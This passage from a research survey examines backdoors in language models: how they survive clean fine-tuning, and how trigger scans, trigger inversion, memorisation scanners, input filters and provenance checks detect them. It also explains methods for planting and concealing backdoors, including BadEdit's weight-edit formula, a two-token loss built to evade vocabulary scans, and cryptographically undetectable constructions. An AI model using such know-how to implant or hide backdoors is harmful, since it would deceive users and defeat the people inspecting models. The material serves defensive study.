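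Souly and colleagues also tested how further training on clean data affects a backdoor. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, and added examples in which a trigger switches the text from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued with clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, and how far it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

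One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so a single test soon after poisoning could give the wrong ranking of two attacks. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

Clean data mixed in with the poison had a different effect from clean data that came afterwards. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The two kinds were shuffled together, so the model kept encountering the trigger throughout training, which doesn't happen when a victim fine-tunes a poisoned checkpoint. The experiment is good evidence that a small number of poisoned examples can implant a backdoor despite much more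 clean data, but it did not test how well the backdoor would last once the poison is gone.

### BadEdit: a backdoor as a stored fact

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the weights directly, by adapting a technique for correcting facts in a model, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The method edits the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which processes each token's list of numbers separately after the attention part has combined information from other tokens.

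In this approach, the feed-forward part works like a memory. It first turns the input into a list of numbers k, called the key, and then uses a matrix W to turn the key into a value, v = Wk. To plant a backdoor, the attacker finds a value that would make the model give the desired output and changes W so that the trigger's key produces it. For a single key, the change is

Δ = r kᵀ(C + k kᵀ)⁻¹,

where r is the difference between the desired value and the present one, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. The matrix C is there to protect normal behaviour. If q = kᵀC⁻¹k, the edit moves the trigger's value by r · q/(1 + q) and the value for another key k′ by r · kᵀC⁻¹k′/(1 + q).

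The number q is large when the trigger's key differs greatly from the keys of ordinary text. If q is 9, the edit makes 90% of the desired change for the trigger. For an ordinary key with kᵀC⁻¹k′ = 0.1, it makes 1% of that change. Because the trigger's key varies with the surrounding sentence, *BadEdit* uses keys from several examples, spreads the edit over neighbouring layers, and adds a second correction for clean examples.

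The same algebra suggests why such an edit might survive fine-tuning. For one clean input with key k′, the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to W is g k′ᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the value. One plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the value for the trigger's key k by −ηg(k′ · k). If the two keys are nearly perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. This protection resembles that of a rare word's embedding but is less complete. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which can alter the trigger's key, and Adam's rescaling breaks the simple form of the update.

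Li and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The victim fine-tuned on the full clean dataset for each of the two classification tasks, and on the Alpaca instructions for the other tasks. The table gives attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

| Planted behaviour | Victim's training | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
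|---|---|---:|---:|
| Label film reviews negative | Clean film reviews | 100% → 100% | 100% → 89.3% |
| Label news items as sport | Clean news items | 99.9% → 99.9% | 100% → 85.1% |
| Name Hungarian as a person's mother tongue | Alpaca | 99.8% → 99.9% | 100% → 99.9% |
| Give a negative opinion on any topic | Alpaca | 96.4% → 82.5% | 96.9% → 84.4% |

Unpoisoned models gave the attacker's output on at most 7.5% of triggered inputs, so these high rates come from the edits. Instruction tuning left the fixed one-word answer intact but weakened the negative opinions, which require a whole response with a particular tone.

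The comparison with BadNet is less fair. On GPT2-XL, BadNet's success rate at producing negative opinions fell from 98.1% to 14.4% after fine-tuning, but it had only 15 training examples, the same number as *BadEdit*. When trained on the whole set of film reviews, BadNet reached 99.3% at release, and the paper doesn't report how well that version survived fine-tuning. The results show that an edit made from very few examples can last, but not that it lasts longer than a backdoor trained on far more data.

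In tests for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open models. BadEdit also had weaker results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the good results on GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) may not carry over to newer models.

### MetaBackdoor: input length as the trigger

All of these backdoors, apart from the belief manipulation, respond to something in the text. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the input's length, and it works through the position information that a model uses to keep words in order. A long conversation can activate the backdoor without anyone typing a special word. The attacker plants it by poisoning fine-tuning data, and as few as 90 examples were enough to do this reliably.

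This attacker can only add examples to the training data, so they cannot use a loss penalty like RIPPLe's to help the backdoor persist.

An attacker can't easily keep a length trigger out of the victim's fine-tuning data. If the victim fine-tunes on long documents, many clean examples will meet the trigger condition and train the model to respond normally. A dataset of short texts may contain few or no such examples. Tests of persistence should therefore include fine-tuning on long conversations, which is also closer to how people build assistants.

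### Ownership marks

Developers sometimes plant harmless backdoors in their own models so they can later show that someone else's model descends from theirs. A secret trigger makes the model output an identifying phrase. The backdoor has to survive other people's fine-tuning, so these developers face the same technical problem as a weight-poisoning attacker.

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such uses on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and report that the planted behaviours can resist tampering. They also describe ownership marks based on backdoors as often more robust to fine-tuning than marks that a program adds while the model generates text. That is a low standard for persistence, because marks of the second kind aren't part of the weights and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out.

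An ownership mark is also easy to preserve because it is usually a fixed phrase in response to an unusual input, and normal instruction data are unlikely to contradict it. Its survival therefore supports the results for gibberish and fixed commands more than those for harmful compliance.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs and check whether the backdoors remain after all training. This would test whether backdoors survive in models larger than academic researchers can afford to train. Researchers could already run such a test on the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and were given harmless triggers during pretraining.

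### Size, clean training and behaviour

Findings differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable, partly because the studies measure different things. In *Agentic Backdoors*, attack success after all training rose with model size for both triggers. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern only for context extraction, and size had no clear effect on the other attacks. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But the coding-agent backdoor discussed earlier survived less well in a 30-billion-parameter model than in one with 7 billion, and *BadEdit*'s classification backdoors weakened more in GPT-J than in the smaller GPT2-XL.

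A larger model may learn a backdoor more easily without retaining it any better. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden behaviours much more readily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but that result doesn't show whether the behaviours survive later clean training. The rise with model size in *Agentic Backdoors* could come from easier learning or better retention, because the base models' success rates were too low to serve as a starting point for comparison. Researchers could separate the two by adjusting the amount of poison until models of different sizes have equally strong backdoors, then giving them the same clean training.

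It is also unclear how the amount of clean training affects backdoors. Long clean pretraining gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, while DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the file-path backdoor in the largest agent. The content of the training probably matters as much as its length. Safety examples train the model directly against jailbreaks, but command-line exercises may never affect the association between a particular file path and a malicious command. None of the pretraining studies varied the amount of instruction tuning while keeping its content the same.

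Survival varies most consistently with the kind of behaviour the backdoor triggers. Gibberish, a repeated prompt, a fixed command and a one-word false fact all survived well in at least some models. These are simple outputs that ordinary instruction data rarely counteract. More open-ended behaviours did worse in two of the experiments. Negative opinions weakened, and the jailbreak failed altogether. The main exception is *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoor survived even though writing insecure code requires a different output for each task. This may be because the attacker could train the behaviour extensively after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors* leaves open whether poisoned web text can plant behaviour that adapts to each situation as durably as it plants a fixed command.

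Public experiments have tested whether backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survive instruction tuning only in models with up to 7 billion parameters, or up to 4 billion when reinforcement learning was added. Souly and colleagues poisoned 13-billion-parameter models but did not instruction-tune them. For backdoors planted after pretraining, the largest model of known size in these persistence tests had 30 billion parameters. Results conflict on how model size affects persistence, so they cannot be reliably extrapolated to the models behind the leading commercial assistants, which are probably far larger.

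## What must a poisoned checkpoint hide, and how can it be detected?

Someone who inspects a downloaded checkpoint doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's chosen output, or whether there is a backdoor, but several signs could still reveal one. The model may be less accurate on ordinary text than it should be, or may disagree with the original model on particular texts. Some of its word embeddings may look odd. A single meaningless word may flip its labels, or an ordinary user may accidentally set off the backdoor by typing something close to the trigger. Researchers who design attacks have made avoiding most of these signs a requirement for the poisoned model.

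### Accuracy, outputs and embeddings

When tuning RIPPLe, Kurita and colleagues allowed clean performance to drop by at most two points, or about 17 sentences in the SST-2 development set. To notice a gap that small, a victim would need an unpoisoned model fine-tuned on the same data, and someone who downloads a "specialised" checkpoint may not have one.

An inspector who has the original model can apply a stricter test by comparing its outputs with the suspect model's on each text. Suppose that both models classify 920 of 1,000 texts correctly. If they make their 80 mistakes on different texts, they disagree on 160 despite having identical accuracy. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) distinguishes global consistency from consistency on each instance. Its method, logit anchoring, keeps the poisoned model's logits (the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities)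 close to the original's on clean data. On three image tasks and two language tasks, this gave better consistency than BadNet and three other methods, especially on individual instances, and made the backdoors harder to detect. FAB's KL term serves a similar purpose. The comparison is most useful before fine-tuning, because afterwards even an unpoisoned model's outputs will differ from the original's.

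Embeddings can reveal the trigger. Embedding surgery starts all five trigger words from the same vector, the average embedding of words such as "great" and "excellent". RIPPLe then adjusts these vectors, but rare words with suspiciously similar embeddings might still stand out. Yang and colleagues' embedding attack changes only the trigger's embedding, so comparing the poisoned checkpoint with the model the attacker started from would immediately identify the trigger, but the attacker has no reason to publish that model. Comparing the checkpoint with plain BERT might work instead, because benign fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of rare words, so a large change in one of them would be suspicious.

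### Triggers that users might notice

Even a trigger word much rarer than "the" can cause accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured these on 5,000 general queries, using triggers made of meaningful words. One-word triggers activated accidentally on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2% or 0.3%. At 10,000 requests a day, those rates would produce 80 to 120 accidental activations for a one-word trigger and 20 to 30 for a two-word trigger.

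In *Rethinking Stealthiness* (2021), Yang and colleagues proposed measuring both false triggering and how visible an attack is to users. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes their attack, in which the backdoor activates only if several trigger words all appear. The attacker's training data include "negative samples", which contain all but one of the words and keep their correct labels. Without these, the model might learn to respond when only some of the words appear, and users would set off the backdoor more often.

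Rare triggers such as "cf" seldom cause accidents, but they look out of place. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) found RIPPLe the most effective of the attacks it compared, at the cost of fluency. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), the paper that introduced POR, measures how conspicuous a trigger is by

S = E · (length of the trigger) / (length of the text),

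where E is the number of insertions needed to change the label. If all of the triggers that Kurita and colleagues inserted were necessary, S was about 9% for each of their datasets.

ONION, an automatic filter, also looks for such words by testing whether removing a word makes a text more predictable to a language model. According to *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), it defends effectively against BadNet and RIPPLES. It examines incoming texts, not the checkpoint, so it can protect a poisoned model in use but doesn't establish that the model is poisoned. It would probably work less well against a trigger like "Nvidia" in a graphics card review, where the word fits the context.

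### Scanning the vocabulary

Kurita and colleagues proposed the first detector for their own attack. It relies on the triggers being rare words that strongly affect the label. The inspector samples texts from outside a suspected target class, inserts one vocabulary word into all of them, and records the label flip rate (LFR). After repeating this for every word, the inspector plots each word's LFR against its frequency in ordinary text. Kurita and colleagues used the Books corpus for these frequencies.

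Word frequencies help separate triggers from words that legitimately affect the label. "Excellent" may flip some negative reviews in an unpoisoned model, but it is common and its meaning explains the effect. The meaning of "cf" would not explain a flipped label. In the plots for SST-2 and OffensEval, the triggers had much higher LFRs than other rare words and were easy to identify.

The triggers were harder to pick out for Enron, which Kurita and colleagues attribute to the weaker attack on spam. The scan can detect only the kinds of trigger it looks for. In long texts, a backdoor may need several copies of its trigger, as the layerwise one did on IMDb, and a scan that inserts each word once could miss it.

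The scan also needs a classifier, since a pretrained checkpoint doesn't predict labels that a trigger could flip. The inspector must first fine-tune the checkpoint, then either guess the attacker's target class or try each class in turn. Testing each of BERT's roughly 30,500 tokens in 100 sample texts takes about 3 million classifications per target class, or less than an hour at 1,000 texts a second.

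### Two harmless words that work together

Kurita and colleagues expected that triggers of several words would require better detectors. Li and colleagues built such a trigger into their layerwise attack. In their example, the model still rates a favourable review 98% positive after the attacker inserts "cf", but rates it 99% negative when both "cf" and "bb" are present.

To get this behaviour, they train on three versions of each text. Let H̃ⁱ be the [CLS] representation after layer i of a text with one of the two tokens, and Ĥⁱ that of a text with both. With the paper's misprint corrected, the loss is

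L = Σᵢ [L_FT(F(Hⁱ), Y) + L_FT(F(H̃ⁱ), Y) + L_P(F(Ĥⁱ), Y_T)].

The first two terms train the classifier F to give the correct label Y to clean text and to text containing only one of the two trigger tokens. Only the third term contains the attacker's label, Y_T. The middle term hides the trigger from the scan by penalising the model if either token alone changes the label.

Li and colleagues then ran a scan with every word in SST-2. The scan exposed the tokens used in their one-token attack. In the two-token attack, neither token flipped labels alone, but the pair did.

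A scan for pairs takes far longer. A vocabulary of V words has V(V − 1)/2 pairs, or nearly V² if order matters. BERT has about 466 million unordered pairs, and testing each on 100 texts would take about a year and a half at 1,000 texts a second. The number of pairs grows quadratically with vocabulary size. Li and colleagues call the growth exponential, but that is true only if the number of tokens in the trigger grows as well.

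They conclude that searching for the combination is not a plausible defence. An exhaustive search is implausible on modest hardware, but an inspector may be able to test fewer combinations. If the attacker used only rare tokens, and 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary are rare enough, there are 12.5 million pairs. Testing them would take about two weeks, or less if several machines shared the work.

Hiding the trigger did not consistently weaken the attack. The table compares label flip rates for the layerwise attack, with clean accuracy (F1 for spam) in brackets.

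| Victim's data | Attacker's data | One token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 56.5% (89.5) | 54.5% (87.5) |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 51.0% (90.5) | 42.0% (90.4) |
| IMDb | IMDb | 44.0% (88.6) | 39.0% (87.2) |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 15.0% (90.0) | 13.8% (89.2) |
| Enron | Enron | 48.4% (98.4) | 72.4% (98.6) |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.4% (98.7) | 32.2% (98.6) |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 81.2% (99.0) | 91.2% (99.2) |
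| Lingspam | Enron | 79.2% (99.4) | 92.0% (99.6) |

On film reviews, the two-token trigger was somewhat less effective in all four cases. On spam it was more effective in all four, which surprised Li and colleagues. They suggest that the model has to learn a connection between the two tokens, which fine-tuning doesn't easily erase. A simpler explanation is that two tokens are a stronger signal than one in a long email. They could have tested this by inserting the one-token trigger twice.

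The two-token models were easier to detect from their accuracy. When the attacker had the victim's own data, accuracy was 5.0 points below that of an unpoisoned BERT on SST-2 and 6.3 points below on IMDb. Both gaps exceed the two points that Kurita and colleagues allowed. On spam, the attacker gained concealment while F1 fell by no more than half a point.

### Searching for a trigger without trying every word

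Later detectors avoid the exhaustive search. Trigger inversion treats the unknown trigger t as something to optimise. For each possible target label, it looks for the t that minimises the average loss

−log p(target label | x with t added)

over clean texts x from other classes. This is the poisoning loss L_P, except that the weights are now fixed and the trigger varies. The search follows gradients in the space of embeddings, and an unusually low final loss suggests a backdoor. The other main approach looks at statistics of the weights and runs no inputs through the model. One version, a meta-classifier, learns from a collection of clean and poisoned models to tell them apart.

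Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models for which clean reference models exist. Trigger inversion needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the US research programme's competitions, particularly as models grew larger.

These competition results may overstate how well the detectors would do against a determined attacker. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the programme, half of them poisoned. The best, which uses trigger inversion, identified 81% of the poisoned models and cleared 96% of the clean ones. Another trigger-inversion method identified 69% and cleared 83%, and a meta-classifier identified 69% and cleared 100%.

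Yan and colleagues then poisoned their own RoBERTa models with three kinds of trigger and varied how intensely the models trained on the poisoned data. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoors harder to detect than ordinary training did. In one case, a detector's accuracy on poisoned models fell from 100% to 0%. Even with ordinary training, one detector found almost none of the backdoors planted with SST-2.

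In a case study, Yan and colleagues examined why trigger inversion failed. After light training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search that found the trigger might still dismiss it. After heavy training, the loss was nearly flat in a wide region around the trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. Heavy training also changed the weight statistics so much that the poisoned models no longer resembled the meta-classifier's training examples. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to those examples.

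Their experiments covered one model architecture and attacks through poisoned fine-tuning data. None of the attacks was built to survive a victim's fine-tuning, so the experiments did not test how RIPPLe's penalty or a layerwise loss affects these detectors.

### Reconstructing triggers from open weights

An inspector can also examine the training text that a generative model reproduces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, extracts memorised text and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these as possible triggers by whether they produce the distinctive patterns in output probabilities and attention that the researchers had observed with real triggers. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's chosen output, and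 it doesn't retrain the model.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The result is strong, and it came only weeks after Reese and colleagues called traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. But 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

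The scanner is designed for fixed triggers. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct, and that variations on a trigger sometimes activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted ones could elicit harmful responses from poisoned models. This makes the exact trigger harder to identify, but an inspector may not need it just to tell whether a model is poisoned.

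Triggers defined by meaning are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only plain sampling, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity, assuming that the inspector already knows the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

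It may also be possible to read a trigger directly from the weights. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated without running the model. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The researchers chose the rule before building these test cases, so it was not tuned to them. But it recovered the trigger in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method.

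None of this shows how a victim's fine-tuning affects detection. Training on clean data could weaken the model's memory of the examples while the backdoor still works, or the reverse.

### Flagging triggered inputs

An alternative is to screen inputs as they arrive, without first determining whether the checkpoint is poisoned. BadActs does this by flagging inputs that produce unusual activations inside the model. When Cui and colleagues applied it to their poisoned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, it flagged 99% of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger and 10% of clean inputs.

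That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs contain the trigger. BadActs would catch 99 of them but also flag 9,990 clean inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A system that withheld every flagged answer would refuse a tenth of legitimate requests. The result also comes from only one model and one attack, which was not designed to keep its activations normal.

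A detector like this can't certify a downloaded checkpoint, because there is nothing to flag until someone enters the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors evade every practical detector. Their two main constructions hide backdoors from different kinds of inspectors.

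The first adds a circuit for checking digital signatures to an existing classifier h. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message w, one bit as y, and the rest as a possible signature σ:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

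The attacker can use the secret key to sign any input and use y to choose the output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. The proof requires only the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist.

A vocabulary scan can find "cf" because there are only about 30,500 tokens to try, but there are far too many possible signatures to search this way. However, the guarantee applies to "black-box" tests, where the inspector can only submit inputs and see outputs. Anyone who downloads the checkpoint also has the weights, and may be able to spot the circuit in them.

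The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It works for two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the network honestly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. For random Fourier features, which use cosines, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For the other kind, which uses ReLU units, the guarantee depends on the assumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Neither proof applies to BERT or modern generative models, whose layers are all trained by gradient descent.

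Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a network can be modified so that later training, by gradient descent on any loss computed from its output, will never change it. The modified network runs three copies of the original in parallel and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the output stays the same. The slope of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero.

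This would be a poor backdoor for a pretrained checkpoint. An attacker needs a model that can learn the victim's task, but this one can't learn anything, so the victim would notice that fine-tuning had no effect. The proof also uses units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, whereas small changes in a transformer's weights change its output probabilities smoothly.

The signature circuit can persist in a more useful way, because training on clean data could change the rest of the network and leave the circuit intact. The circuit always gives the same negative output on inputs without a valid signature, and with a suitable final unit, the gradients for its weights are all zero. Clean training would then leave those weights unchanged, as it does the embedding of a word that never appears in the data, although weight decay could still damage them. The circuit would also have to control whatever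 output layer the victim adds for a new task, which the proof does not cover because it concerns a finished classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors hidden even from someone with the weights can survive gradient descent. They describe their findings as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That holds for the backdoors they construct, but they think backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, and nearly all the attacks on language models described so far use poisoned data.

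### What a file hash can prove

If inspection can't guarantee that a checkpoint is clean, its origin matters more. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is a checksum that changes completely if a single weight changes slightly. If a download's hash matches the one BERT's developers published, the file is almost certainly theirs. Comparing the hashes would expose an attacker who runs a fake mirror, if the victim gets the correct hash from another source.

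A hash check would not expose a poisoned model that an attacker publishes as "specialised", because the hash matches the attacker's own file. A mismatch does not prove poisoning either, because converting a model to another file format or storing its weights in fewer bits also changes the hash.

Microsoft scans some of the models that it offers for malware, but such scans can't find a learned backdoor either.

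Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the finished model's hash won't match any that the original developers published. To trace the model to a trusted checkpoint, the victim must record the checkpoint's hash before training and keep a record of the training. Reese and colleagues recommend such provenance checks as one layer of defence, together with filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use.

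### Why a model needs a second test after fine-tuning

Tests on the downloaded checkpoint can miss a backdoor that isn't active yet, such as the version of FAB with a keyword or the command-running backdoor that emerged during instruction tuning.

A checkpoint needs testing before fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuned model later tests clean, because comparisons with the original model's outputs are easiest to interpret before the victim changes the weights. It also needs testing after each later change, since a backdoor too weak to notice after one round of training may become stronger in the next. These changes include quantisation, which activated FAB's advertising backdoor more reliably than fine-tuning did.

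The victim can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, for example with a high learning rate or a modified form of LoRA. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, even when the defender knows the model is poisoned. So a victim who has found one trigger and trained the model until that trigger stops working can't be sure that no others remain, and may do better to start again from a checkpoint with a known origin.
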